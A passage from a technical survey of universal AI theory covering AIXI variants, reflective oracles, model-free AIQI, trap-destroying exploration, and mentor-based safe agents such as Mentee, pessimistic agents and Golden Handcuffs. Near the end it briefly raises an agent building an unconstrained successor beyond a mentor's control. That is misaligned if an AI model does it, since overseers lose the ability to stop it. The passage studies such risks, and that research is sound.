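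AIXI would jump, because it plans its later actions and assumes that it will carry them out. But that assumption can be wrong. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into such a room, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out. Which of the two does better depends on whether an agent controls its future actions.

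### A class that contains its own best agents

A class of policies that contains Self-AIXI is hard to build because the agent's policy depends on ζ, and ζ depends on the class. Game theorists had already faced the same circularity. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players in infinitely repeated games. They proved that if each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, the players come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Such a prior is said to contain a grain of truth. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies of players whose priors are over that class.

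*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators get 3/4 each and two defectors get 1/4 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. The class consists of policies that cooperate until some step t, or until the other player defects, and then defect for ever. If the other player is going to defect from step 10, a patient player does best to defect from step 9, and that policy is in the class. For any prior over the class, the Bayes-optimal policy is also in the class. But if the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the Bayes-optimal policy falls outside it. This is typical, since a Bayesian agent usually needs more computing power than anything in its class. AIXI isn't computable, so its class of computable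 environments excludes any environment that contains another AIXI.

The known solution uses reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions beyond the reach of ordinary programs. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does machine T, run on input x with access to this same oracle, output 1 with probability greater than p?" The machines here can toss coins and output 0 or 1. The oracle must follow these rules:

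- If T outputs 1 with probability above p, the answer is yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, the answer is no.
- In every other case the oracle may answer as it likes, including at random.

The freedom in the last rule prevents paradoxes. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. Neither always answering yes nor always answering no can be correct. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and then any answer is allowed. No other probability of answering yes works. For example, if the oracle answered yes 70% of the time, the machine would output 1 only 30% of the time, and under the rules the oracle would always have to answer no.

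The oracle also fills in the missing probability when a machine may never halt. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle's answers switch from yes to no at some value of p between 0.5 and 0.8, and that value becomes the machine's completed probability of outputting 1. A program can find it by halving the interval with each question, and twenty questions narrow the interval to less than a millionth. Every machine in the class therefore defines probabilities that sum to 1.

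The mixture over all these machines is itself one of them. An optimal policy for any environment in the class is also one, because the agent can ask the oracle which of two actions has the higher value. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and the agent can take either action. The agent therefore never has to detect exact ties, which were one of the obstacles to computing AIXI in the limit.

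Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm lists all questions and builds the answers in stages. At stage k, it assigns rough answers to the first k questions, runs each machine in those questions for k steps and checks that nothing contradicts the rules. If it can't extend the earlier answers consistently, it backtracks. Each stage has finitely many candidates, so the early answers eventually stop changing.

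*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the construction to any finite number of actions and percepts. It also fully solves Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which the 2016 paper had not quite solved. Bayesian players with priors over this class converge to a near-equilibrium in known repeated games. In unknown games a grain of truth isn't enough, because Bayesian players may still explore too little. Thompson samplers do explore enough, and the probability that each one plays a near-best reply goes to one, even if none of them initially knows that the others exist.

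Earlier work by Dean Foster and Peyton Young had seemed to rule out such results. They considered games like matching pennies, where a predictable player loses, so good players must choose at random. A Bayesian player randomizes only when two actions have exactly equal value, and a tiny random change to the rewards almost always breaks the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it doesn't allow arbitrary changes like this. The oracle's choices about machines that never halt can also make the two actions equal in value.

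The solution requires all players to use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues concede is hard to justify for separate people or machines. The assumption is more reasonable for one agent that predicts itself. They show that with a shared oracle, the class of policies contains a version of Self-AIXI that breaks ties at random. They also correct the definition of Self-AIXI, because the published formula uses the policy weights from before the action being evaluated, whereas the agent should first update them on that action. In sink or swim, the agent should therefore use the probability of swimming that ζ gives after a jump. These results do not establish the off-policy condition, which nobody had shown to hold for any pair of classes.

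### AIQI: predicting reward without a model of the world

*A Model-Free Universal AI*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, removes the mixture over environments as well. Its agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), predicts only how much reward will follow an action. Practical reinforcement learning often uses such methods, which are called model-free. All earlier universal agents that were proven optimal used a model of the environment, and whether an agent could do without one was an open problem.

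The quantity that AIQI predicts is the discounted reward over the next H steps,

(1 − γ) · ( rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹ · rₜ₊ₕ₋₁ )

where the last index is t + H − 1. AIQI rounds this return down to a multiple of 1/M, which leaves M possible levels. A return-predictor is a rule that takes a history and an action and gives each level a probability. AIQI keeps a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors and uses the mixture's average return for each action as its estimate of that action's value. With probability 1 − τ it takes the action with the highest estimate. Otherwise it picks an action uniformly at random.

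A percept is available one step after the prediction, but the agent must wait for H rewards before it can calculate a return, which makes Bayesian updating awkward. AIQI therefore keeps N separate mixtures, where N is at least H, and updates each one with the returns from only every Nth step. With H = 3 and N = 5, the mixture that AIQI uses at step 21 has been updated with the returns for steps 1, 6, 11 and 16. The return for step 16 depends on the rewards at steps 16, 17 and 18, which the agent already has.

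AIQI faces a new form of the grain-of-truth problem, because each mixture must contain the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy, and that policy depends on the mixture. The class of return-predictors that a program with a reflective oracle can compute meets this condition if such a program can also compute the environment and AIQI may break ties at random.

### From one-step gaps to the whole gap

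Given a grain of truth, AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal for any ε > 0. This means that, with probability one, the gap between the optimal value and the value of its policy eventually stays below any number greater than ε. As usual, the proof starts from the fact that the agent's predictions become accurate along its own path.

Random exploration extends this accuracy to other action sequences. If the agent has A actions, it takes each with probability at least τ/A at every step, so any particular sequence of k actions has probability at least (τ/A)ᵏ. An error about what follows that sequence would therefore cause an error at least (τ/A)ᵏ times as large in the predictions about the agent's actual future. Since the errors about the actual future vanish, the errors about what follows the sequence must vanish too.

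Let π be AIQI's policy. The one-step gap after a history h is what the agent could gain by choosing its next action perfectly and then continuing as usual:

δ(h) = max(a) Q(π, μ; h, a) − V(π, μ; h)

Once the estimates are accurate, this gap is small, because the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. The whole suboptimality gap satisfies

gap(h) ≤ δ(h) + γ · E[ gap(h′) ]

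where h′ is the history one step later, after the action for which the optimal policy's lead over AIQI is greatest. The same inequality applies to gap(h′), and so on. After L rounds,

gap(h) ≤ γᴸ + E[ δ(h₀) + γδ(h₁) + … + γᴸ⁻¹ · δ(hₗ₋₁) ]

where h₀ is h and the last history is the one L − 1 steps later. The first term covers whatever gap remains after L steps. It needs no further argument, because no gap exceeds 1 and the discount shrinks it to γᴸ. This is how the proof avoids the off-policy condition. Catt and colleagues had to assume that a bad action wouldn't lead to a much larger gap. Here the gap may be as large as possible, as long as it lies far enough in the future.

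The chain needs accurate return predictions for imagined histories up to L − 1 steps ahead. The spacing N must therefore exceed H by at least L − 1, so that the mixture for the imagined step already has all its earlier returns. In the example with H = 3 and N = 5, the agent has the return for step 16 by step 19, so the mixture for step 21 can evaluate futures that start two steps earlier, at step 19.

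For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the theorem divides the permitted gap of 0.1 into five shares of 0.02.

| Source of the gap | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whatever follows the last link of the chain | Spacing N of at least 104, which gives L = 39 and γᴸ ≈ 0.016 |
| Rewards after the H steps | H = 66 |
| Rounding of returns | M of at least 1,000 levels |
| Random actions | τ of at most 0.001 |
| Errors in prediction | They shrink with experience |

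For the last row, with two actions, the proof applies only once the predictions about the agent's whole future are within about 10⁻¹²⁹ of the truth, because exploration may produce a given sequence of 39 actions with a probability that small. AIQI may do well much earlier, but the theorem doesn't show this. The guarantee is also weaker than Inq's, whose gap goes to zero. AIQI explores at a fixed rate for ever, which limits how small a gap the proof can establish. It can't avoid this by switching exploration off, since no deterministic policy can guarantee an ε below 1/4 in the class of all computable environments.

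AIQI also comes within ε of the Bayes-optimal value in any mixture over the class, although it never calculates a mixture. The gap in a mixture is at most the weighted average of the gaps in its candidates, and AIQI has a small gap in every candidate that keeps its weight. The comparison starts from the history AIQI has produced, including its exploration, so this result doesn't mean AIQI behaves like AIXI from the start.

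The same argument repairs Self-AIXI. If the agent picks a random action with probability τ at each step, it comes within some ε of the optimum, where ε depends on τ. The proof requires a grain of truth but no off-policy condition. In sink or swim with τ = 0.001, the agent jumps by accident about once in 2,000 steps. Once in the water, it swims unless another random choice makes it sink, a 1 in 2,000 chance. If it faces such crossings repeatedly, ζ comes to predict that the agent swims, and the agent starts to jump on purpose.

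### Learning from another agent's record

A Bayesian planner can learn the red button's odds from data in which another policy pressed it. AIQI can't always use such data, because it learns the value of taking an action and then behaving as the policy in the data did. If that policy isn't its own, the value may mislead it.

The counterexample in *A Model-Free Universal AI* uses short episodes with a reward at the end. In its smallest version, an episode has two steps. Left followed by left gives a reward of 1, left followed by right gives 0, and any episode that starts with right gives 0.2. The agent that produced the data followed a first left with a second left only 10% of the time, so episodes in the data that start with left earn 0.1 on average, while those that start with right earn 0.2. Apart from its rare random actions, AIQI therefore starts with right and gets 0.2 per episode, although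 it could get 1 by choosing left twice.

AIXI would combine the two left actions, and by Hutter's self-optimising theorem it learns from such records whenever some policy can. Predicting returns takes less computation than modelling the world, but returns depend on both the world and whoever was acting, and AIQI cannot separate the two influences.

### One model for actions and percepts

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. A more direct approach is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if a single program had produced both. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse joint AIXI, an agent that plans with such a model. Because the agent's actions change the weights of its hypotheses, they can count as evidence about the world.

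Joint AIXI's actions may be too complicated for any program in its class, so the usual learning theorems don't apply. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. In their test environment, each percept repeats the latest action. For some sequence of actions, the joint model's probability for the correct next percept doesn't converge to 1, and the product of these probabilities goes to zero. AIXI's ordinary mixture takes the actions as given, so the same product never drops below the weight it gives this environment.

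Rescaling the joint model's probabilities to add up to one partly solves the problem, because the rescaled model learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. We don't know whether anything similar holds for stochastic environments. We also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful sequences, so the negative result doesn't show that the agent fails.

With a reflective oracle, the agent's class includes its own actions, so the usual merging theorem applies again. Wyeth shows that the joint model and the two separate mixtures then assign every history the same probability up to a constant factor. Whether an agent starts with separate or joint beliefs about itself and the world, it can learn whether the two are connected.

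The connection matters most when the world contains other agents like oneself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops this case with agents that hold beliefs over "universes", each of which describes the agent together with its environment. Suppose such an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma above against a copy of itself, and believes the copy will make the same choice with probability p. Cooperating is worth 0.75p and defecting is worth 1 − 0.75p, so the agent cooperates if p is above 2/3. Standard game theory holds the other player's choice fixed, so defecting always yields 0.25 more. Philosophers call the first way of reasoning evidential decision theory, because it treats one's own choice as evidence, and the second causal decision theory.

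A universal prior gives far more weight to a universe in which two agents run the same program than to one in which they run unrelated programs, because the first has a shorter description. If both agents run the same 1,000-bit program, the description includes it only once, whereas two unrelated programs of that length take about 2,000 bits. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct universal agents that have a grain of truth about such universes and can predict one another consistently.

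These agents converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. This guarantee is limited because an agent may never test those beliefs. For example, an agent that always cooperates because it expects its twin to match a defection never finds out whether the twin would. The paper also defines an embedded equilibrium based on the agents' true similarities, but the convergence theorem covers only the subjective kind.

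## The danger of exploring everything, and agents with mentors

An agent can enter a trap and still count as asymptotically optimal. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, it will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability one in any true environment that meets one condition.

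### What "destroyed" and "incapacitated" mean

The theorem holds for every event, good or bad. An event here is anything whose occurrence can be determined from a complete history. The paper deliberately does not specify which event counts as destruction. It could be "all rewards are 0 from some step onwards" or "the agent's actions no longer affect its percepts".

An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps getting real chances to cause it. More exactly, there must be a kind of situation that a program can recognise and that recurs forever, and a computable policy that causes the event with probability at least ε when the agent follows it for k steps from there, for some fixed k and ε > 0. Otherwise, the event has become inaccessible.

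An agent is incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible. This sounds like good news, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out that mental hospitals keep even pens from some patients, because a pen is enough to do oneself harm. A person who can never again do anything possibly fatal has lost most of the ability to act. (The word fits a chess program badly, since a chess program never had that ability.)

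The condition on the true environment, called the No Heaven Assumption, is that the agent's value eventually stays below some fixed bound less than 1. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as it doesn't get near-maximal rewards over almost its whole effective horizon.

### Why the agent must try everything

Suppose a robot passes a steep ramp every day. Each trip down the ramp earns nothing and has a 1% chance of wrecking the robot. The robot goes down five times and then never again.

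There is a second environment that is identical to the true one until the robot's sixth trip, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. It is computable if the true environment is. Because the robot never makes the sixth trip, it receives the same percepts in both. In the second environment, the optimal value at the top of the ramp is 1, but by the No Heaven Assumption the robot's value stays below 1 by some fixed amount. This gap recurs every day, so the robot isn't strongly asymptotically optimal in the second environment.

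The same argument works for a seventh trip, an eighth and so on, so a strongly optimal robot must go down the ramp infinitely often. It also works for plans of several steps. If the robot completes the first two steps of a plan infinitely often, it must also complete the third infinitely often, because the environment might give a reward of 1 forever after that step. The paper calls this the Try Everything Lemma.

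The theorem follows because the robot survives n trips with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 trips and about 0.004% for 1,000. It can survive indefinitely only if the ramp and every other recurring danger eventually become unreachable.

A slightly milder result holds for weakly optimal agents. They must try everything in situations that make up a positive share of their time steps in the long run, so the result doesn't cover a ramp that appears only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Cohen, Catt and Hutter add that Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling try everything even where the No Heaven Assumption fails.

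The theorem doesn't specify when the destruction happens. The known agents try short plans early, so a fatal plan with only one step, such as driving off a cliff, could destroy them soon. They may take an astronomical time to try a particular plan of twenty steps, and a real machine could wear out first.

Most research on reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that every mistake is reversible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare this with the common assumption that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm that assumes a bell curve often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one that assumes mistakes are reversible may fail catastrophically, because that assumption rules out catastrophes.

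### Bayes-optimality or guidance?

One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful every day. AIXI would behave the same way, and the paper calls giving up exploration "reasonable behavior".

In a LessWrong discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked why the paper calls for more theory about the "parenting" of artificial agents instead of recommending Bayes-optimality, if the theorem doesn't apply to Bayes-optimal agents.

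Cohen answered that parenting and Bayes-optimality go together, since a Bayes-optimal agent is the simplest kind to parent. How much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior. Cohen granted that it balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal agent does, but nothing shows that its balance is the right one. A parent can lead it to situations where learning and safety conflict less, as human parents do when they let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck.

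Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, defended a middle way. People try unfamiliar foods without knowing whether they will like them, but they are confident that the food won't poison them. An agent with a good enough model could likewise explore where it is uncertain about the reward but confident that nothing irreversible will happen. This seems right, but people are confident about the food because others have already eaten it, or something like it. Shah's proposal works once the agent has such knowledge, and a mentor is one way to supply it.

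### Mentee: leaving exploration to someone else

A mentor is a trusted policy, human or artificial, that can act in the agent's place. It also sets a more modest standard for the agent, which has to approach or exceed the mentor's value instead of approaching the best possible value.

AIXI can keep doing worse than another policy only if its mixture underestimates that policy's value. An agent that has to match only a mentor's policy therefore needs to learn only what happens when the mentor acts, and it can learn this by letting the mentor act.

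Cohen, Catt and Hutter built an agent called Mentee on this idea. It explores on nearly the same schedule as Inq, based on expected information gain, but the gain covers the mentor's policy as well as the environment. The mentor chooses the action on exploratory steps, and Mentee takes the Bayes-optimal action on all others.

If the horizon is bounded and the prior has finite entropy, the chance that Mentee asks the mentor goes to zero with probability one, and in the long run Mentee's value is at least the mentor's. Mentee may do better, since it can notice that some of the mentor's actions are pointless.

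It did so in a small test on a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and a trap gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The result fits the theory, though it is generous to assume a mentor that knows every trap.

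Mentee is safe only when it explores. On its other steps it maximises expected reward, and if its model generalises badly, it may take actions that lead to a disaster the mentor would never have risked.

### Planning for the worst likely case

Cohen and Hutter tried to make the other steps safe too. Their pessimistic agent adds candidate environments to a set, starting with the one it currently considers most probable, until the set holds more than a fraction β of its total belief. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across that set.

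In the safe-or-risky choice with a trap, suppose environment A, where the risky action gives a reward of 1 forever, has a weight of 0.9 and the trap has a weight of 0.1. AIXI takes the risky action because its expected value is 0.9, while the safe action's is 0.5. A pessimist with β = 0.95 keeps both environments on its list, so it values the risky action at 0 and chooses the safe one. It takes the risky action only when A's weight is above 0.95.

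This agent would hardly explore by itself, so it also has a mentor. At each step, it draws one environment and one hypothesis about the mentor's policy at random from its beliefs. It asks for help if the mentor's value in that draw exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if its pessimistic value is 0. If true rewards stay above some positive minimum, the probability of asking goes to zero and the agent at least matches the mentor in the long run.

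The safety result concerns any event E that a program can detect within given limits on time and memory. The agent is never the first to cause E, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the starting weight of the true environment μ, and c measures how w(μ) compares with the weight of an environment that copies μ until E happens and then gives reward 0 forever. Until E happens, the agent can't tell the two environments apart from experience, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent always keeps the second one on its list.

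The guarantee requires extreme pessimism. If w(μ) is 2⁻²⁰ and c is 2⁻¹⁰, β must be within about 10⁻¹¹ of 1 for a 99% guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that μ has a much larger weight when the agent takes over.

### Golden Handcuffs: an agent with much to lose

The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* is cautious because of the scale of its rewards, so it can maximise ordinary expected value. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards down to −L, where L may be very large. Once the agent is doing well and expects to keep doing well, it has little to gain and a great deal to lose from trying anything new.

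If L = 999, the trap in the example above gives a reward of −999 for ever instead of 0. Taking the risk is then better than staying safe only if A's weight exceeds 0.9995, compared with 0.5 for AIXI. Keeping the imagined range at 0 to 1 and squeezing the true rewards into its top thousandth would have the same effect.

Ebtekar and Cohen give the agent one or more mentors and two rules for handing over control. At each step, unless a mentor is already in the middle of a longer turn, the agent does the following:

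1. If the highest value that any policy has in its mixture is −1 or less, a mentor takes this step.
2. With probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for about ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.
3. If neither rule applies, the agent takes the Bayes-optimal action.

The first rule is for safety. If the mixture assigns probability p to receiving reward −L forever, no policy has a value above 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to bring in a mentor, however good the other possible futures look.

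If true rewards are never negative, the expected number of these safety handovers over the agent's whole life is at most

L · ln(1/w(μ)) / (1 − γ)

For L = 999, γ = 0.9 and w(μ) = 2⁻²⁰, this is about 138,000 steps. Discounting makes the near future matter most, so the limit is finite even though confidence in the whole future can grow more slowly than any computable function.

The second rule is for learning, and its handovers never stop, though they become rarer. The chance of starting one is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million. Each one also lasts longer, so the share of steps that mentors take falls more slowly than the chance of a handover. For γ = 0.9, and leaving out safety handovers:

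| Step | Chance of a random handover | Length | Share of steps taken by mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | about 12 steps | 57% |
| 1 million | 1% | about 23 steps | 19% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | about 35 steps | 3% |

The last column follows from the first two numbers in each row. At step one million, for example, the agent takes 99 steps of its own on average before a mentor takes 23. A more patient agent relies on its mentors for longer. With γ = 0.99, the mentors' turns are ten times as long, and mentors still take about 70% of the steps around step one million.

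The turns have to lengthen because a mentor's plan may bring rewards only late. With γ = 0.9, a turn of 12 steps covers about 72% of the discount weight and one of 23 steps about 91%, so the agent learns more about the mentor policy's value as the turns get longer.

### The regret bound against the best mentor

Let g(t) be the amount by which the best mentor's value exceeds the agent's at step t, or 0 if the agent is at least as good. For large T, Ebtekar and Cohen prove that

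E[ g(1)² + g(2)² + … + g(T)² ] ≤ constant · T^(2/3) · ln T

The constant depends on L, γ, w(μ) and how often the agent chooses the mentor in question. So for any ε > 0, the expected number of steps up to T on which g(t) is at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). Mentee and the pessimistic agent have no such rate.

We can see where the 2/3 comes from by letting the chance of a random handover at step t be t^(−a) and looking for the best a. Up to step T, the agent spends about T^(1−a) steps on random handovers, ignoring logarithms, and on each of them it may do worse than the best mentor. The loss from these steps falls as a rises.

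The other loss comes from ignorance about the mentors. By the convergence theorems, the agent's total squared error about its own future is at most ln(1/w(μ)). Since a mentor takes over with probability t^(−a), an error about what follows from the mentor's policy can be about tᵃ times as large as the error about the agent's own future. Squaring and summing these larger errors gives about T^(2a). The two losses balance when 1 − a = 2a, so a = 1/3 and both are of order T^(2/3).

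The bound applies to squared gaps. For the sum of the gaps themselves, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a weaker bound of order T^(5/6), up to logarithms, so the average gap still goes to zero.

The bound is weak because its constant is so large. With a single mentor, L = 999, γ = 0.9 and w(μ) = 2⁻²⁰, the full bound stays above T until about step 2 × 10²³. Since no squared gap exceeds 1, the bound gives no information before then. The agent may learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

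### Simple events need a precedent

The safety theorem covers any event E that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant C, the same for every event, such that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the Bayes-optimal part of the agent never causes E before a mentor has done so. Nobody has to tell the agent what E is, or that it is bad.

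The proof uses the candidate environments in which rewards drop permanently to −L once E happens. Experience before E can't reduce their share of the agent's belief, which is at least 2^(−K(E)), up to a constant factor. If L is large enough, this possibility lowers the value of any history in which E has just happened to −1 or less. The Bayes-optimal policy acts only when some action is worth more than −1, and then takes the best one, so it never takes an action that completes E.

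If a mentor causes E, the agent immediately hands over control, and the mentor can take precautions or shut the agent down. After enough precedents, the agent may cause E itself. If L is 1,000 times as large as the theorem requires, mentors must cause all of the first 36 occurrences of E.

Unlike the pessimistic agent's guarantee, this one holds with certainty and doesn't depend on the weight of the true environment. But it depends heavily on how simple the disaster is to describe, because each extra bit of description doubles the required L. If K(E) + C is 30 bits, L must be about a billion, and the regret bound becomes informative only after more than 10⁵⁹ steps. Describing a real catastrophe in terms of sensor readings and motor commands could easily take far more than 30 bits.

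An agent with a large L may also call in a mentor because of trivial novelty. For example, "the current step is number 10¹⁰" counts as a simple event because the number is short to write down, so the agent may call in a mentor at that step even if nothing else is new.

### What the mentor has to supply

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object that the reward guarantees of Mentee and the pessimistic agent compare the agent with the mentor from the agent's own current history. Like asymptotic optimality, these guarantees therefore don't penalize an agent for having entered a trap. The regret bound for Golden Handcuffs has the same problem, since g(t) also starts from the agent's own history. The Golden Handcuffs safety theorem partly addresses this, but only for traps with short enough descriptions.

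Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same state, let each act independently and compare their total rewards. They prove that both the regret and the number of requests for help can grow more slowly than time, even with irreversible mistakes and infinitely many states. Their agent asks for help when it is about to take an action that the mentor has not shown it in any state close enough to the current one.

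This stronger guarantee needs stronger assumptions. The environment must be a Markov decision process, and the right action in one state must be nearly right in similar states. If n numbers describe a state, regret and requests both grow roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, each comes to about 32,000 for n = 1 but more than 500,000 for n = 10. The agent also learns only from the mentor's actions and ignores rewards, so it cannot learn how to do better than the mentor.

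All these results assume a good mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen require only that mentors know a safe action, which is easier than recognising every dangerous one. But a mentor must also act well in situations that the agent or another mentor has created. This can be hard even for a careful mentor, just as a careful surgeon who takes over halfway through someone else's operation may not know what to do.

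The Golden Handcuffs agent also can't tell good novelty from bad. If a result is simple enough to describe but takes superhuman skill, and the mentors never achieve it, the safety theorem implies that the agent won't either. A bolder mentor would loosen this limit, but someone would first have to show that such a mentor is safe.

Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without handcuffs. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

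Finally, the agent uses the universal prior, so no computer can run it. The work on the pessimistic agent shows how to restrict the class to environments that a program can simulate within set limits, but planning in such a class is still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate the prior well enough for the same trick with rewards to work in practice, but they have not yet tested this in experiments.

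## Approximate agents in theory and simulation

Nobody can run the ideal mixture or the full planning tree, so a working agent needs a substitute for each. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) analyses an agent that plans with a learned predictor instead of the mixture. Other researchers have replaced both parts and run the resulting agents on small tasks.

### How far a planner can trust a learned model

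Suppose we train a predictor ρ on episodes of a fixed length, each in an environment drawn from the prior, with a fixed behaviour policy choosing the actions. The best possible predictor for this data is the mixture ξ. Let η be an upper bound, in bits, on how much ρ's log loss exceeds ξ's over an average training episode.

The agent then follows some other policy π, which may often go where the behaviour policy rarely went. Pick a number c of at least 1. A branch is poorly covered if π reaches it more than c times as often as the behaviour policy does, with both frequencies calculated in ξ. Let δ be the probability that π enters a poorly covered branch during an episode. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, then

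| V(π, ξ) − V(π, ρ) | ≤ δ + √( (ln 2) · c · η / 2 )

For c = 10 and η = 0.001 bits, the square root is about 0.06. If π also has a 2% chance of entering a poorly covered branch, the predictor's estimate of π's value is off by at most 0.08.

In a poorly covered branch ρ may be completely wrong, but no episode is worth more than 1, so these episodes add at most δ to the error. In the other branches, each prediction error occurs at most c times as often as it did in training. The divergence between ρ and ξ there is then at most cη, and Pinsker's inequality gives the square-root term. Raising c to 1,000 means fewer branches count toward δ, but it increases the second term to 0.59.

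A planner that picks the best policy in ρ can lose value in ξ by overrating that policy and by underrating the policy that is best in ξ. If both policies are well covered at c = 10, the total loss in ξ is at most 0.12. If the agent also chooses from a finite list of policies, and every policy that isn't optimal in ξ falls at least 0.2 short of the optimum, this bound implies that the loss is zero.

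These bounds compare the agent with the best policy in the mixture, as AIXI's optimality theorem does, so they guarantee little about performance in a single environment. In one of Suwandi's examples, two environments are equally likely. Action 0 gives a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and action 1 does the reverse. Both actions have an expected reward of 0.5 in the mixture, so an arbitrarily small error in ρ can switch the planner from action 0 to action 1. The switch leaves the expected reward in the mixture unchanged but reduces the reward in the first environment from 1 to 0.

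### Why planners find the optimistic errors

A planner compares a huge number of plans and picks the one with the highest estimated value, so overestimates affect its choice much more than one would expect from their frequency in the training data.

Suwandi gives an example in which an agent chooses between two actions, 0 and 1, L times. The agent receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 if it always chooses 0, and with probability 1/2 otherwise. The predictor is right about every sequence except the all-zero one, for which it predicts 3/4. For L = 20, a behaviour policy that tosses coins produces the all-zero sequence about once in a million episodes, so the error adds less than a millionth of a bit to the average loss. But the planner picks that sequence and earns 1/4 on average instead of 1/2.

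Exact AIXI corrects an overestimate by acting on it and observing the result. Suwandi's analysis holds ρ fixed, so the planner in that analysis would make the same mistake in every episode.

The opposite error can also occur. Suppose the behaviour policy always takes a safe action worth 0.5, and another action is worth 0.9. Because the other action never occurs in training, the predictor may value it at 0.1 without incurring any training loss. The planner then stays with the safe action and gets 0.4 less than it could, even though η is 0.

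### Errors in rare environments

An average over the prior can also hide large errors in environments with little weight. If μ has weight 2⁻²⁰, only about one training episode in a million comes from it. Let κ be the largest ratio between the frequencies with which π and the behaviour policy reach the same branch. Suwandi proves that the expected total squared prediction error during an episode in μ is at most

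2 ln 2 · ( K(μ) + κ · η · 2^K(μ) )

For K(μ) = 20 and η = 0.001, the learned predictor's limit is about 1,500 if κ = 1 and about 14,600 if κ = 10, compared with 13.9 for the exact mixture in the same environment. Each extra bit in the description of μ roughly doubles the learned predictor's limit but adds only a constant to the exact mixture's limit.

A better proof could not remove the exponential growth. Suwandi constructs an environment that starts with a string of percepts too irregular to compress, so the mixture rarely produces it. After the string, the environment outputs 0 at every step, but ρ predicts 0 and 1 with equal probability. Suppose the mixture produces the string with probability 2⁻²⁰ and the behaviour policy then takes the same actions as π with probability 0.1. Each such prediction raises the average training loss by at most 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ bits, so a budget of 0.001 bits allows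 more than 10,000 of them in a row. Infinitely many computable environments have errors of this order, even if ρ must be computable.

The factor 2^K(μ) matters only once the history distinguishes μ from the other candidates. As long as all candidates give the history the same probability, ρ has trained on the same situation in all of them, so the factor disappears.

A single computable predictor also can't keep η fixed as episodes get longer. For any such predictor, some program generates a sequence in which the predictor gives each bit a probability of at most 5/8. If that sequence has weight w in the mixture, the predictor's divergence from ξ grows by at least about 0.68w bits per step. Suwandi's bounds therefore apply to episodes of a set length and can't replace the convergence theorems, which cover an unlimited lifetime.

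The bounds are especially demanding for the Golden Handcuffs agent. Its imagined rewards range from −L to 1, which multiplies any error in its values by L + 1. With L = 999, an error of 0.06 becomes about 60. The ideal agent calls a mentor when its best value is −1 or less. To be certain of never missing such a call, the approximate agent would have to call a mentor whenever its estimate is below about 58. No value exceeds 1, so a mentor would act at every step. For the agent to act at all, the error before scaling must be below 0.002, which requires an η of about a millionth of a bit when c = 10.

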